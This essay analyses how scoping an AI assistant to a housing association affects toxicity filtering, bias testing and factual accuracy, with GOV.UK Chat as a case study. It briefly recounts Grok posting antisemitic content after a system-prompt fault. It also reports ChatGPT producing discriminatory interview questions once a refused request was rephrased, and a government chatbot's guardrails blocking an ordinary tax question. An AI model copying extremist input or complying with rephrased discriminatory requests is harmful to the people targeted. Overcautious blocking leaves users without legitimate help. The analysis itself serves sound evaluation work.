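| Per million replies (invented) | Assistant, strict | Open twin, strict | Open twin, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies caught | 90 | 900 | 500 |
| Toxic replies missed | 10 | 100 | 500 |
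| False alarms, quoted or depicted offence | close to 0 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| False alarms, other replies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Loosening the filter spares about 7,900 legitimate replies per million but lets through 400 more toxic ones. At a billion replies a day, that is 400,000 more toxic replies. If the association loosened its filter the same way, its officers would make about three fewer checks a week, but misses would rise from 10 to 50.

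About 8% of the strict filter's flags are correct for the assistant and 9% for the twin, so the filter is no more accurate in the narrow setting. The advantage of that setting is that a person can review the flags. If the twin produced a billion replies a day, its filter would flag 9.9 million of them daily. At two minutes per flag, the provider would need about 41,000 people working eight-hour shifts to review them. Software therefore has to make nearly all of these decisions, and a false alarm usually means that the novelist or the translator gets no answer.

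### Text unlike the training data

The 90% catch rate is the least certain figure in this calculation, because classifiers often do much worse on kinds of text they were not trained on. Perspective was trained on online comments, but people who want something toxic from a chatbot often phrase it as a polite question or instruction, which looks quite different from a rude comment.

In the same tests on Vicuna prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool of the time caught 11.7% of the toxic ones. HateBERT, another classifier, caught 77%, but only 6% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Lin and colleagues then trained copies of one small model on different data. The copy trained on a mixture of six older datasets caught 37% of the toxic prompts, and half of its flags were correct. The copy trained on Vicuna prompts caught 69%, and 76% of its flags were correct.

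The benchmark consists of prompts from 2023, but the association wants to screen replies. Models that read a policy have since scored higher on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports a harmonic mean of precision and recall of 79% to 80% for gpt-oss-safeguard, compared with 72% for Lin and colleagues' best prompt classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard still makes many errors, and nobody has tested it on a landlord's replies.

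The association can't measure the filter's catch rate from its logs, because at the assumed rate of toxic replies, 3,000 replies have less than a one-in-three chance of including one. Staff could instead write 200 demeaning replies that a landlord's assistant might produce, many without swear words, and mix them with ordinary ones. If the filter catches only 60% of the demeaning replies, it will miss 40 of the 100 toxic replies rather than 10. Staff also need to run the test in each language the tenants use. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored an abusive word 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi, so a threshold of 0.7 would have stopped only the English one.

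False alarms also affect some groups more than others. Early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later studies found that it flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often. If the association's filter has similar faults, the tenant reporting a homophobic slur on her door will wait longer for a reply than a neighbour reporting a scratched door. Staff should therefore check how many replies the filter delays and which tenants those replies are for.

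Abusive messages from tenants can warn of toxic replies from the chatbot. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of user-shared chatbot conversations, classed 2.9% of users' messages as toxic. The chatbots' replies were generally less toxic than the messages, but on every platform more toxic users tended to get more toxic replies. This is only a correlation, and some of the replies may have quoted the user, but the association could easily apply a stricter threshold after an abusive message.

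### Side effects of detoxifying a model

Besides using a filter, which doesn't change the model, developers can try to make the model itself less toxic. Welbl and colleagues studied the effects of this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed training documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. They also had the trained model write up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping when a separate classifier accepted one, and tried steering the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it wrote.

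These methods worked very well as measured by Perspective scores. Given 25 attempts at a toxic prompt, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time. Combining the strictest training-data filter with the check on continuations cut this to 8%. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest data filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

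The strictest data filter kept only 22% of the documents, and the model trained on them predicted text about as poorly as a model a third its size. The loss in performance was greatest on text by and about minorities. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but afterwards it did worse on text about the women. It also lost more ability on African American English than on White-aligned English, and more on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested detoxified models on harmless tweets that used minority identity words or African American English, and Welbl and colleagues describe its results as consistent with theirs.

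Prediction tests can also hide this kind of harm. Developers measure a model's loss, which is higher when it predicts text badly. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on the output accepts any given text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

Suppose a filter rejects text about actresses 99 times in 100. The model would then almost never write about actresses, but its loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 0.046, from about 3.4.

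Later work still reports side effects in newer models, although Welbl and colleagues' model is now very old and current developers have better methods. *UniDetox* (2025) found that putting a safety instruction before the prompt did little to detoxify three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and made their text less varied. Hartmann and colleagues add that developers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so nobody could tell from the grades what the filter had wrongly removed.

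All this gives the association a reason to screen strictly with a filter instead of relying on the provider to train slurs out of the model, which would affect every customer. The association can hold back any reply about rent that contains a slur and still use the same model, without the filter, to translate a tenant's evidence of abuse.

### Grok in July 2025

A model that passes its tests can also become toxic later if the software around it changes. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts replies publicly on the social network X. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* dates a faulty update to Grok's surrounding software to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific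 behavior'* reported.

xAI deleted posts, according to KnowTechie, and suspended Grok's ability to post, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. Its apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, blamed an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot". For 16 hours, old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the fault as an outdated instruction in the system prompt, which led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X. xAI said that it had removed the code and restructured the system, and it promised to publish the new system prompt.

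The company also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But on 12 July, after spending several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, Musk wrote that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." These statements are hard to reconcile, but both may be partly true, since an instruction to copy extremist posts does most damage when the model readily follows it.

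The name "MechaHitler" soon reappeared in answers from xAI's new model, Grok 4. xAI found that when people asked for the model's surname, it searched the web and picked up the meme, according to a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. xAI changed the prompts again.

Testing the model by itself before 7 July would not have caught the faulty update, but a filter on the replies might have. Such a filter is hard to configure for an open chatbot, because many people ask about Hitler for good reasons. The tenants' assistant would almost never need to mention him, so a simple word list could send any reply that does to an officer. The assistant also answers from the handbook and the association's own pages, which contain no strangers' posts. An officer could still paste a bad instruction into the system prompt, so the association should keep the filter in separate software that the same mistake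 can't disable.

### Whether newer models still need this

The leading models of 2026 are much less toxic than those in the early studies, so one could argue that the scope of deployment hardly matters for toxicity any more. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes its older safety tests as relatively saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show further progress. It found Astra at least as safe as its predecessor across its tests and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics.

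High scores on the older tests can be misleading, however. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b responded acceptably 99.6% of the time on the older test for hate and related abuse. On harder conversations, OpenAI's report gives lower scores of 89.5% for non-violent hate and 83.2% for threatening harassment. Like other tests that use difficult prompts, the harder set doesn't measure error rates in ordinary traffic, so neither kind of test shows how many replies per million are toxic.

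Anthropic's results were also mixed. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. The system prompt on Anthropic's chatbot reduced these problems. Anthropic has since released an upgraded model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

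An open chatbot can't refuse every historical exercise that asks it to speak as an extremist, because students and novelists have legitimate reasons to ask. A chatbot restricted to a landlord's business can refuse all such requests, since they are out of scope whatever the reason. Restricting the subject therefore still helps against the sort of request that gets toxic language from a 2026 model.

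The objection is stronger for toxic replies that nobody tried to provoke. Suppose a better model produces a tenth as many toxic replies, while the strict filter and other traffic stay the same. The open twin's filter would then catch 90 toxic replies per million and still raise about 9,000 false alarms, blocking 100 legitimate replies for each toxic one. The provider might reasonably loosen the filter and rely more on the model. The association's filter would catch 9 toxic replies and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That ratio is slightly worse, but checking every flagged reply would take the association's officers only about 34 hours over five and a half years.

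## Screening for bias

A toxicity filter scores each reply separately, so it would miss most bias. Suppose the housing association's assistant now turns each repair request into a ticket and marks it urgent or routine. Staff have to compare its marks across many requests to find out whether it treats leaks reported by Black and white tenants alike.

Before testing for bias, staff have to choose which people to compare, by which attribute, and with which measure. The association takes tenants who reported repairs in the past year, groups them by the ethnicity they gave on their tenancy forms, and compares the share of each group's requests marked urgent. A tester who compared the politeness of replies to old and young tenants might reach the opposite conclusion about the same assistant, and both conclusions could be correct.

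### Three measures of equal treatment

Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the assistant marks a request urgent and $Y=1$ that the request really is urgent, and let $A$ and $B$ be two groups of tenants. Demographic parity holds if the assistant marks the same share of each group's requests urgent. Bouchard measures departures from it as

$$DP = \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B) \right|$$

Equal error rates require the assistant to be wrong equally often for both groups. A false negative is an urgent request that the assistant marks routine, and the gap in false negative rates is

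$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, A) - P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, B) \right|$$

A false positive is a routine request that the assistant marks urgent. Bouchard advises comparing false negatives when a decision gives people help and false positives when it punishes them. For repairs, the association should therefore look mainly at false negatives. False positives would matter more if the assistant chose which tenants to send warning letters about arrears.

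In counterfactual testing, staff run each request twice and change only the attribute, for example by changing the tenant's name. If $f(x)$ is 1 when the assistant marks request $x$ urgent and 0 otherwise, the average effect over $N$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x_i^{A}) - f(x_i^{B})\right]$$

This test doesn't require anyone to know which requests are really urgent.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 42% of one group's requests and 36% of the other's really are urgent, perhaps because the first group lives in older buildings. An assistant that made no errors for either group would still fail demographic parity by six percentage points. It could achieve parity only by marking some requests wrongly. Bouchard recommends demographic parity for screening job applicants but not for predicting disease, where the true rates may differ.

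### A six-point gap in urgent repairs

The association takes 1,000 repair requests from white tenants and 1,000 from Black tenants, matched by type of fault and age of building. The assistant marked 42% of the white tenants' requests urgent and 36% of the Black tenants' (these figures and the rest of the example are invented). The gap is six percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample by chance, is

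$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{1000} + \frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points. The gap is nearly three times that size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The true gap probably lies between 2 and 10 points. With only 100 requests from each group, the standard error would have been 6.9 points, and staff could have concluded very little.

Some rules would allow this gap, since the lower rate is 86% of the higher one. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of any other group's.

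The association should not pass the assistant yet, because it doesn't know whether the assistant is making mistakes. The association asks surveyors to judge all 2,000 requests with the names and the assistant's marks removed.

| Invented results | White tenants | Black tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marked urgent by the assistant | 420 | 360 |
| Really urgent | 400 | 400 |
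| Urgent but marked routine | 32 (8%) | 80 (20%) |
| Routine but marked urgent | 52 (9%) | 40 (7%) |

The assistant marked 20% of Black tenants' urgent requests as routine, compared with 8% of white tenants'. The six-point gap in marks had hidden a 12-point gap in this error, which leaves people waiting for urgent repairs. If the surveyors had instead found 420 and 360 urgent requests and agreed with every mark, the assistant would have had no fault to fix, though the association might have asked why one group's homes were in worse condition.

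Until staff find the cause, an officer should check every request that the assistant marks routine. Staff can look for the cause with a counterfactual test that runs each request under two names. The names should be Mrs Clarke and Mrs Okafor, because swapping Mr Clarke for Mrs Okafor would change sex as well as ethnicity. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the assistant marks 30 urgent only when Mrs Clarke signs them and 10 urgent only when Mrs Okafor does. The net effect is two percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6. The error is smaller than before because each request is compared with itself. Some marks would change even if staff ran the same request twice under the same name, but those changes should roughly cancel out.

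The name therefore seems to explain about a third of the gap, and the association can remove that part by hiding the name from the model. The other four points must come from something else in the messages. Perhaps some tenants write "water coming in" where others write "ceiling about to collapse". The association could use a form that asks everyone where the water is and how fast it is coming in, and set the urgency from the answers. It should then test again on new requests.

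Swapping names can also mislead. Raman and colleagues cite the "Norwegian salmon" problem, in which researchers changed words in a sentence to test for stereotypes but confused nationality with race. A test is more convincing if staff base it on messages tenants actually sent and use altered versions of them only to find the causes of any bias.

### The case that a general-purpose model cannot be fair

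The association could run this test because it had one task, one set of tenants and surveyors who knew the right answers. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that nobody can establish fairness in this strict sense for a general-purpose model as a whole. Earlier researchers had shown that several common fairness measures cannot all hold at once in real conditions. Anthis and colleagues argue that even one nontrivial measure is unattainable for such a model.

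Anthis and colleagues question the idea that a model is fair if it never sees the sensitive attribute. When married couples noticed that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs defended itself by saying that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but text has no such column, and language models can readily infer an author's age, sex and location from their writing. Removing the clues also damages the text. In an example they give, a woman's childhood in Portugal makes a trip to South America easy for her. If someone cuts Portugal from the story, the reader can no longer work out that she probably went to Brazil.

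Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no single target population. A city that predicts reoffending can check its predictions against the people who live there, but the results may not carry over to another city. They cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations someone might apply it to. The training text doesn't settle which population to use, because it is not a database of people.

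Different uses also require opposite treatment of the same attribute. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, and someone drafting an email about sexism at work needs a model that can interpret an account of what happened. Removing every attribute that could be sensitive in some setting would leave a model of little use to anyone. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model that developers have "debiased" to avoid racist language. It may no longer be able to find clauses in old property deeds that bar people of certain races from living on the property.

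The last argument is that fairness in the parts of a system does not guarantee fairness in the whole. Suppose one tool marks 40% of each group's requests urgent, and another finds the landlord responsible in 50% of each group's requests. Both tools satisfy demographic parity. If tenants get a same-day visit only when the request is marked urgent and the landlord is found responsible, 30% of white tenants and 15% of Black tenants could get one. This could happen if the two tools tend to select the same white tenants but different Black tenants.

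The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problems. They also leave open how far a model could satisfy the existing measures. The argument about populations rules out a guarantee for everyone, but a provider could still publish separate results for groups such as women in Brazil and pensioners in Leeds. The argument about conflicting uses holds only if developers cannot make a model treat sex differently from one task to the next. Anthis and colleagues think this is infeasible with current training methods, though they suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in each context.

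Restricting deployment also addresses only part of their argument. The association has chosen its population and its task, so it can decide that ethnicity should not affect repairs. But tenants' messages still contain clues to their ethnicity, and two tools that are each fair can produce unfair visits when combined. The association therefore has to test the whole process up to the plumber's arrival.

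### Ten thousand tests

Anthis and colleagues want developers to test fairness in particular contexts, and they note that the work multiplies with every use, attribute and population. Suppose the provider of the open twin picks 50 uses, 10 attributes and 20 populations. That makes

$$50 \times 10 \times 20 = 10{,}000$$

tests. At 2,000 judged replies each, as in the repair example, the provider needs 20 million judgements. At two minutes a reply, this would keep about 380 people busy for a year. Pairs of attributes, such as being both Black and disabled, would add another 45,000 tests.

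The provider could reduce this work by reusing replies. If it knew all 10 attributes of every user, it could judge 2,000 replies for each use and population and sort the same replies by each attribute, which would need only two million judgements. But it rarely knows that much about its users, and small groups would need extra samples.

Running so many tests also makes each result harder to interpret. If staff treated a gap of two standard errors as a warning, about 500 of the 10,000 tests would raise one by chance even if the model had no bias. To make even one false warning unlikely, staff would have to ignore gaps smaller than about 4.6 standard errors, or 10 percentage points here, and would then miss the association's six-point gap.

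Anthis and colleagues suggest using AI to write and grade the tests, which would reduce the labour, but they warn of "bias all the way down", since a grading model may miss the same problems as the model it grades. The association's surveyors could check a few hundred of an AI grader's verdicts about leaks, but the provider would need a similar check for each of the 50 uses.

### Measuring bias in open chatbots

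Even so, researchers have learned a good deal about bias in open chatbots. In an early study, *Adding Guardrails to Advanced Chatbots*, Wang and Singh (2023) asked ChatGPT for 10 short stories, 10 poems and 10 limericks about each common American occupation. The share with female pronouns closely followed the share of women in the job, with correlations of about 0.98. They asked whether the share ought to be half, match the whole population, or match the occupation, as ChatGPT's did. A tester has to choose one of these standards before calling the result biased, and a novelist and a careers adviser might reasonably choose differently.

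The best evidence that a provider can measure bias in an open chatbot comes from OpenAI, which in 2024 compared ChatGPT's replies to people with different names. ChatGPT can know a user's name and use it in its replies. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* covers three measures, two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, 66 tasks in nine domains, and six models. The methods could detect subtle but systematic differences between groups. Raman and colleagues point out that only OpenAI could have done this study, because it depended on sensitive internal data.

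The study covered many tasks but few kinds of people. It focused on English and common American names, and many users never give a name. If we count sex and ethnicity as two attributes and American users as one population, the 66 tasks make 132 tests for each measure. Covering 10 attributes and 20 populations would require 13,200 tests, so OpenAI covered about 1% of them.

OpenAI ran a successor to this test on its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026. In each conversation, a user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates whether the replies to male and female names differ in a harmfully stereotyped way, and OpenAI found these ratings consistent with human ratings. OpenAI chose the test's more than 600 prompts because they often drew biased replies from an older model, GPT-4o-mini. It considers these prompts ten times as hard as ordinary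 traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use.

That makes the test good for finding faults, but the estimate for normal use is weak. The factor of ten may not hold for a new model whose biases appear elsewhere. Choosing prompts on which GPT-4o-mini did badly also favors every other model, since one that was equally biased overall would probably do better on those prompts.

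According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the industry has no agreed definition of political bias, so OpenAI wrote its own rulebook and judged GPT-5's answers to 500 prompts against it. A better score will not reassure a critic who thinks the rulebook is slanted. The tenants' assistant avoids this dispute by not discussing politics.

Tests on single prompts may also understate bias in longer conversations. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) reports bias ratios both on single prompts and accumulated over five turns of conversation. The ratio rose from 3% to 41% for Gemma 3 12B, from 13% to 46% for Qwen3 8B, and from 4% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. If the five-turn ratio counts every conversation with at least one biased reply, some of this rise is automatic, because a model has five chances to produce one. Five independent chances at the single-prompt rates would give about 16% for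 Gemma, 50% for Qwen and 19% for Llama. That could explain Qwen's result, but the ratios for Gemma and Llama were much higher. These are small models, and the conversations were tests of bias rather than ordinary chats. A provider still can't assume that a model which passes on single prompts will also pass in longer conversations.

### What providers and deployers might disclose

Raman and colleagues accept that nobody can set one standard of fairness for a general-purpose model, so they propose duties to gather and share information instead. Providers would study how their training decisions affect later bias, and disclose which organisations use their models and for what. If a tenant complained that a landlord's assistant had discriminated, an investigator could then tell whether other landlords' assistants run on the same model and show the same fault. Without that information, the provider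 and the landlord can blame each other, because it is unclear whether the model or the landlord's instructions caused the fault.

Raman and colleagues ask deployers to disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the system uses personal information to tailor its replies, and what people use it for. The association could report most of this fairly easily. Ethnicity is harder, because nobody would have found the gap in repairs without it, but a record of who is an immigrant or gay can put people at risk if it reaches someone who would misuse it. They therefore want organisations to keep such data separate and collect as little as they can. The association might let one analyst match ethnicity to tickets and show housing officers only the totals. Some of the disclosures could go only to auditors rather than to the public.

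They also want tests before and after release, on real and artificial data, by insiders and outsiders. The repair test used real requests after release, but the association was auditing itself. An outside auditor might have asked why the test compared only two ethnic groups, or why it left out tenants who phone because they can't use the website.

Disclosure can still fail to change anything. Raman and colleagues concede that it does not guarantee accountability, and that heavy reporting rules could favour large companies over small ones. At a housing association with one analyst, reporting on bias could take up the analyst's whole year and leave no time to look for it.

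### Narrow uses that decide who gets a job or a home

The association found the bias in its urgency marks because it had limited the task enough to measure it, but the limits did not make the bias less harmful. A narrow system that allocates jobs or housing can do more harm than an open chatbot. Raman and colleagues note that even simple statistical models can discriminate severely in hiring or credit. They would judge a system by how serious the harm is, whether people can avoid it, how many people it affects, and which groups bear it.

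Suppose the association used its model to rank 2,000 applicants for 200 homes, with 1,000 equally eligible applicants in each of two groups. If the ranking gave 120 homes to one group and 80 to the other, 20 households would lose homes that equal treatment would have given them. A stereotyped fairy tale from the openly released version is a small harm by comparison, though that version may produce a great many of them. Its users can also stop using it, while a housing applicant usually can't choose which software ranks the application.

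The harm grows if many landlords use the same model. If five landlords decided independently and each rejected half of the applicants, about 3% of people who applied to all five would be rejected by all of them. If all five relied on one model that ranked people the same way each time, that share could be 50%. Raman and colleagues fear that the same people would then also be disadvantaged in work and education.

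Researchers can audit a narrow service before it does much damage. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), for example, audits open models that answer library reference questions. A library's worst answer is usually less serious than the loss of a home, so the same gap between groups might be tolerable in a library service but not in a housing service. Bouchard's framework leaves deployers to agree on acceptable limits with experts and the people affected.

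An open chatbot can also be used to allocate jobs without its provider knowing. Wang and Singh asked ChatGPT for interview questions for a programmer "based on race and gender", and it refused. When they asked for questions for "a black female programmer", it complied, and several of the questions were about challenges she had faced. For a disabled programmer, it suggested asking about medical appointments, which Wang and Singh say is illegal in the United States. It also wrote code that counted people as good programmers if they were between 25 and 40. The model is old, but any manager can still make such requests of an open chatbot without applicants knowing.

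Having a person approve each decision is not enough protection. New York City exempted hiring tools with human oversight from its law on automated hiring, yet Raman and colleagues cite studies showing that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. An officer who sees a ranked list may simply offer homes to the people at the top. The association's scope statement already forbids the assistant to make judgements about people, and the association should keep that rule for lettings. If it drops the rule, it should check both the model's rankings and its officers' final offers for bias.

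## Screening for factual errors

Unlike most bias, a factual error can be spotted in a single reply if staff know the right answer. For the tenants' assistant, they can usually look up the answer in the handbook. If someone asks the open twin whether Roman senators could own ships, its provider has no such handbook to check, and two historians might disagree about whether the reply is correct.

An agreed source also makes it clear when the system should not answer. If the handbook doesn't cover a question, the assistant can say so and pass the question to a person. An open chatbot rarely has such a clear stopping point, because people have written about almost every topic.

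GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot built by Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), is a good test of how much these advantages help. It answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and anything else covered by guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The range of subjects is broad, but GDS restricts the source, so every answer is supposed to come from guidance that a department has already published.

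### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype in 2023 on a GPT-3.5 model and invited 1,000 people to try it. According to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the answers were not accurate enough for a government website. A few presented false information as fact, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS has since changed the system a great deal, but the current version still uses retrieval-augmented generation.

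The Government Digital Service (GDS) first chooses which of GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages the chatbot can use. It removes documents likely to contain personal data or unsuitable for a chatbot, which left about 100,000 pages in October 2025, according to the system's official record, GDS's *DSIT*. Software splits these pages by heading into about 700,000 passages. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the new version goes to the chatbot's search index. A civil servant can therefore update a benefit rate by editing one page, without anyone retraining the model.

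Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that GDS excludes from the chatbot's content the detailed manuals that HMRC, the tax authority, publishes on how it applies the law. The chatbot may therefore lack access to a correct answer that exists on GOV.UK.

GOV.UK Chat's software rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number. A language model then classifies each remaining question by what the user wants. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes categories such as greetings, requests for advice, and questions that GOV.UK content can answer. The model selects a way to respond to each, and it can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. GDS added the option to ask for clarification after a pilot in which some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question.

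For questions that it can answer, the system searches for relevant passages. An embedding model turns the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

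The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. This sort of search could match a tenant's "boiler off since sat" to a passage headed "Loss of heating", although the two share no words. GDS then adjusts the ranking by type of document so that current and relevant guidance comes first.

One of Anthropic's Claude models receives the question and the best passages, with instructions to answer only from those passages and cite the ones it uses. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant page.

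GDS has guardrails before and after this step. The first blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything. The second passes the finished answer through a language model again to check its tone and quality and make sure it doesn't give advice. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

These checks can block useful answers. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and did not get a useful answer in several attempts. On the third, the writer received a message that the response did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines. The question is close to a request for advice, but many people with an ordinary interest in inheritance tax would phrase it that way.

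GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to reply, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users found this acceptable, though they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. GDS is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would have to redesign some guardrails, because checking a whole answer is of limited use if the user has already read part of it.

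### Six ways to mark an answer

GDS judges the system by six criteria. With each change, it tries to improve at least one without making any of the others worse. The table illustrates the criteria with invented faults in the tenants' assistant.

| Criterion | What it requires | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer follows the retrieved text | Gives a true fact about boilers that is not in the handbook |
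| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and out-of-scope questions get suitable handling | Explains how to pay rent to a tenant who reported a leak |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with the source | Gives last year's rent |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | "Repairs are free", without the exception for damage by tenants |
| Reliability | Performance and answers stay consistent | Promises a visit in five days on Monday and ten on Tuesday |
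| Reputational safety | The answer contains nothing inappropriate | Jokes about a tenant's debts |

A reply can be grounded in the retrieved text and still be wrong. For example, it might faithfully repeat a passage about sheltered housing to a tenant in an ordinary flat. Software that checks groundedness by comparing the reply with the retrieved text may miss this error, because the error is in the choice of passage.

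It therefore helps to test each step separately, which GDS does with software called *govuk-chat-evaluation*. Suppose the handbook covers 98% of tenants' questions, the search finds the right passage for 96% of those, and the model uses the passage correctly 96% of the time. The share of questions with a right answer is then

$$0.98 \times 0.96 \times 0.96 \approx 0.90$$

A better model could raise this to 94% at most. To get past 94%, the association would have to improve the handbook and the search. It might drop the search, because a short handbook can fit entirely in the prompt.

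### From 76% to 90%

GDS's earliest benchmark put accuracy at 76%, and its latest figure is 90% across all topics. GDS attributes the improvement to its data scientists' work and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers. The tools include a language model that estimates factual precision (how much of what the answer states is correct) and factual recall (how much of the ideal answer it includes). ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support* reports that in an earlier pilot for businesses, HMRC experts scored the answers and the team compared them with examples that content designers had written.

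The marking is strict, because an answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard that GDS applies to published content, and many of the answers that failed did answer part of the question. But GDS both built the system and published the score. It does not give separate results for the answers marked by people and those marked by software, so a reader can't tell how much the 90% depends on one language model's marking of another's answers.

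GOV.UK Chat also answers only 88% of in-scope questions. If both percentages apply to the same questions, 1,000 in-scope questions produce these results:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answered, fully accurate | 792 |
| Answered, not fully accurate | 88 |
| Not answered | 120 |

So about 79% of people with a suitable question get a fully accurate answer. Readers who saw only the 90% figure would overestimate how often the service helps, but if they saw only the 79%, they might think it misleads one person in five.

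Some of the 88 inaccurate answers contain no false statements, but an omission can mislead people just as badly. When the Which? writer asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot's answer correctly included the £1,000 tax-free allowance but omitted the rule that a landlord has to choose between it and deducting actual expenses. A landlord who claimed both would file an incorrect tax return and, as Which? notes, would still be responsible for any tax or penalty.

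Average accuracy across all topics can also hide poor accuracy on one of them. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot common tax questions and found lower accuracy than GDS had reported, though from a much smaller sample. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) uses the example of a person who gives a house to a sister. The chatbot answered that no capital gains tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

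LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay a winter fuel payment. The chatbot first answered with a confident no, although other income could take the person over the £35,000 limit. It then suggested checking this, but some readers will stop at the first line.

GDS and LITRG could both be right. If a quarter of questions were about tax and the chatbot answered 75% of those and 95% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy would be 90%. A deployer should therefore report results by subject and set a higher standard where mistakes cost users money.

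GDS counted 508 attempts by pilot users to trick the chatbot into inappropriate or harmful responses, and the chatbot's guardrails stopped them all. The $3/n$ rule would put the success rate below about 0.6%, but the attempts are not a random sample of future attacks, because most people in a pilot have little reason to persist as a determined attacker would. GDS could also count only the attempts it recognised, and it acknowledges in its own record that testers could not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

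### When to decline

A deployer can reduce the number of wrong answers by making the system decline more often. Suppose a right answer does a user $b$ units of good, a wrong one does $c$ units of harm, and declining does neither. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it does more good than harm on average when

$$pb > (1-p)c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when $p$ is above 0.9. With GDS's figures, the 792 accurate answers would do $792b$ of good and the other 88 would do $88 \times 9b = 792b$ of harm, so the service would have no net benefit. This calculation overstates the harm for GOV.UK Chat, since many of the 88 answers are partly right, but it is reasonable for questions about eviction.

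Suppose the system can identify 200 of its 880 answers as doubtful, and 60 of those 200 are wrong (these figures are invented). If it declines those 200 questions, it gives 652 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and its accuracy rises to 96%. The good now exceeds the harm by $400b$, but 320 people in every 1,000 get no answer. Some of them will ask an open chatbot instead, so the association planned to have a housing officer ring them back.

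The method works only if the system can identify doubtful answers. A restricted system can use evidence such as whether its search found a passage that addresses the question. The fluency of a language model's answer doesn't show whether it is reliable. When there is little guidance on a question, GDS prefers a partial answer, or none, to misleading information.

### General chatbots on questions about government

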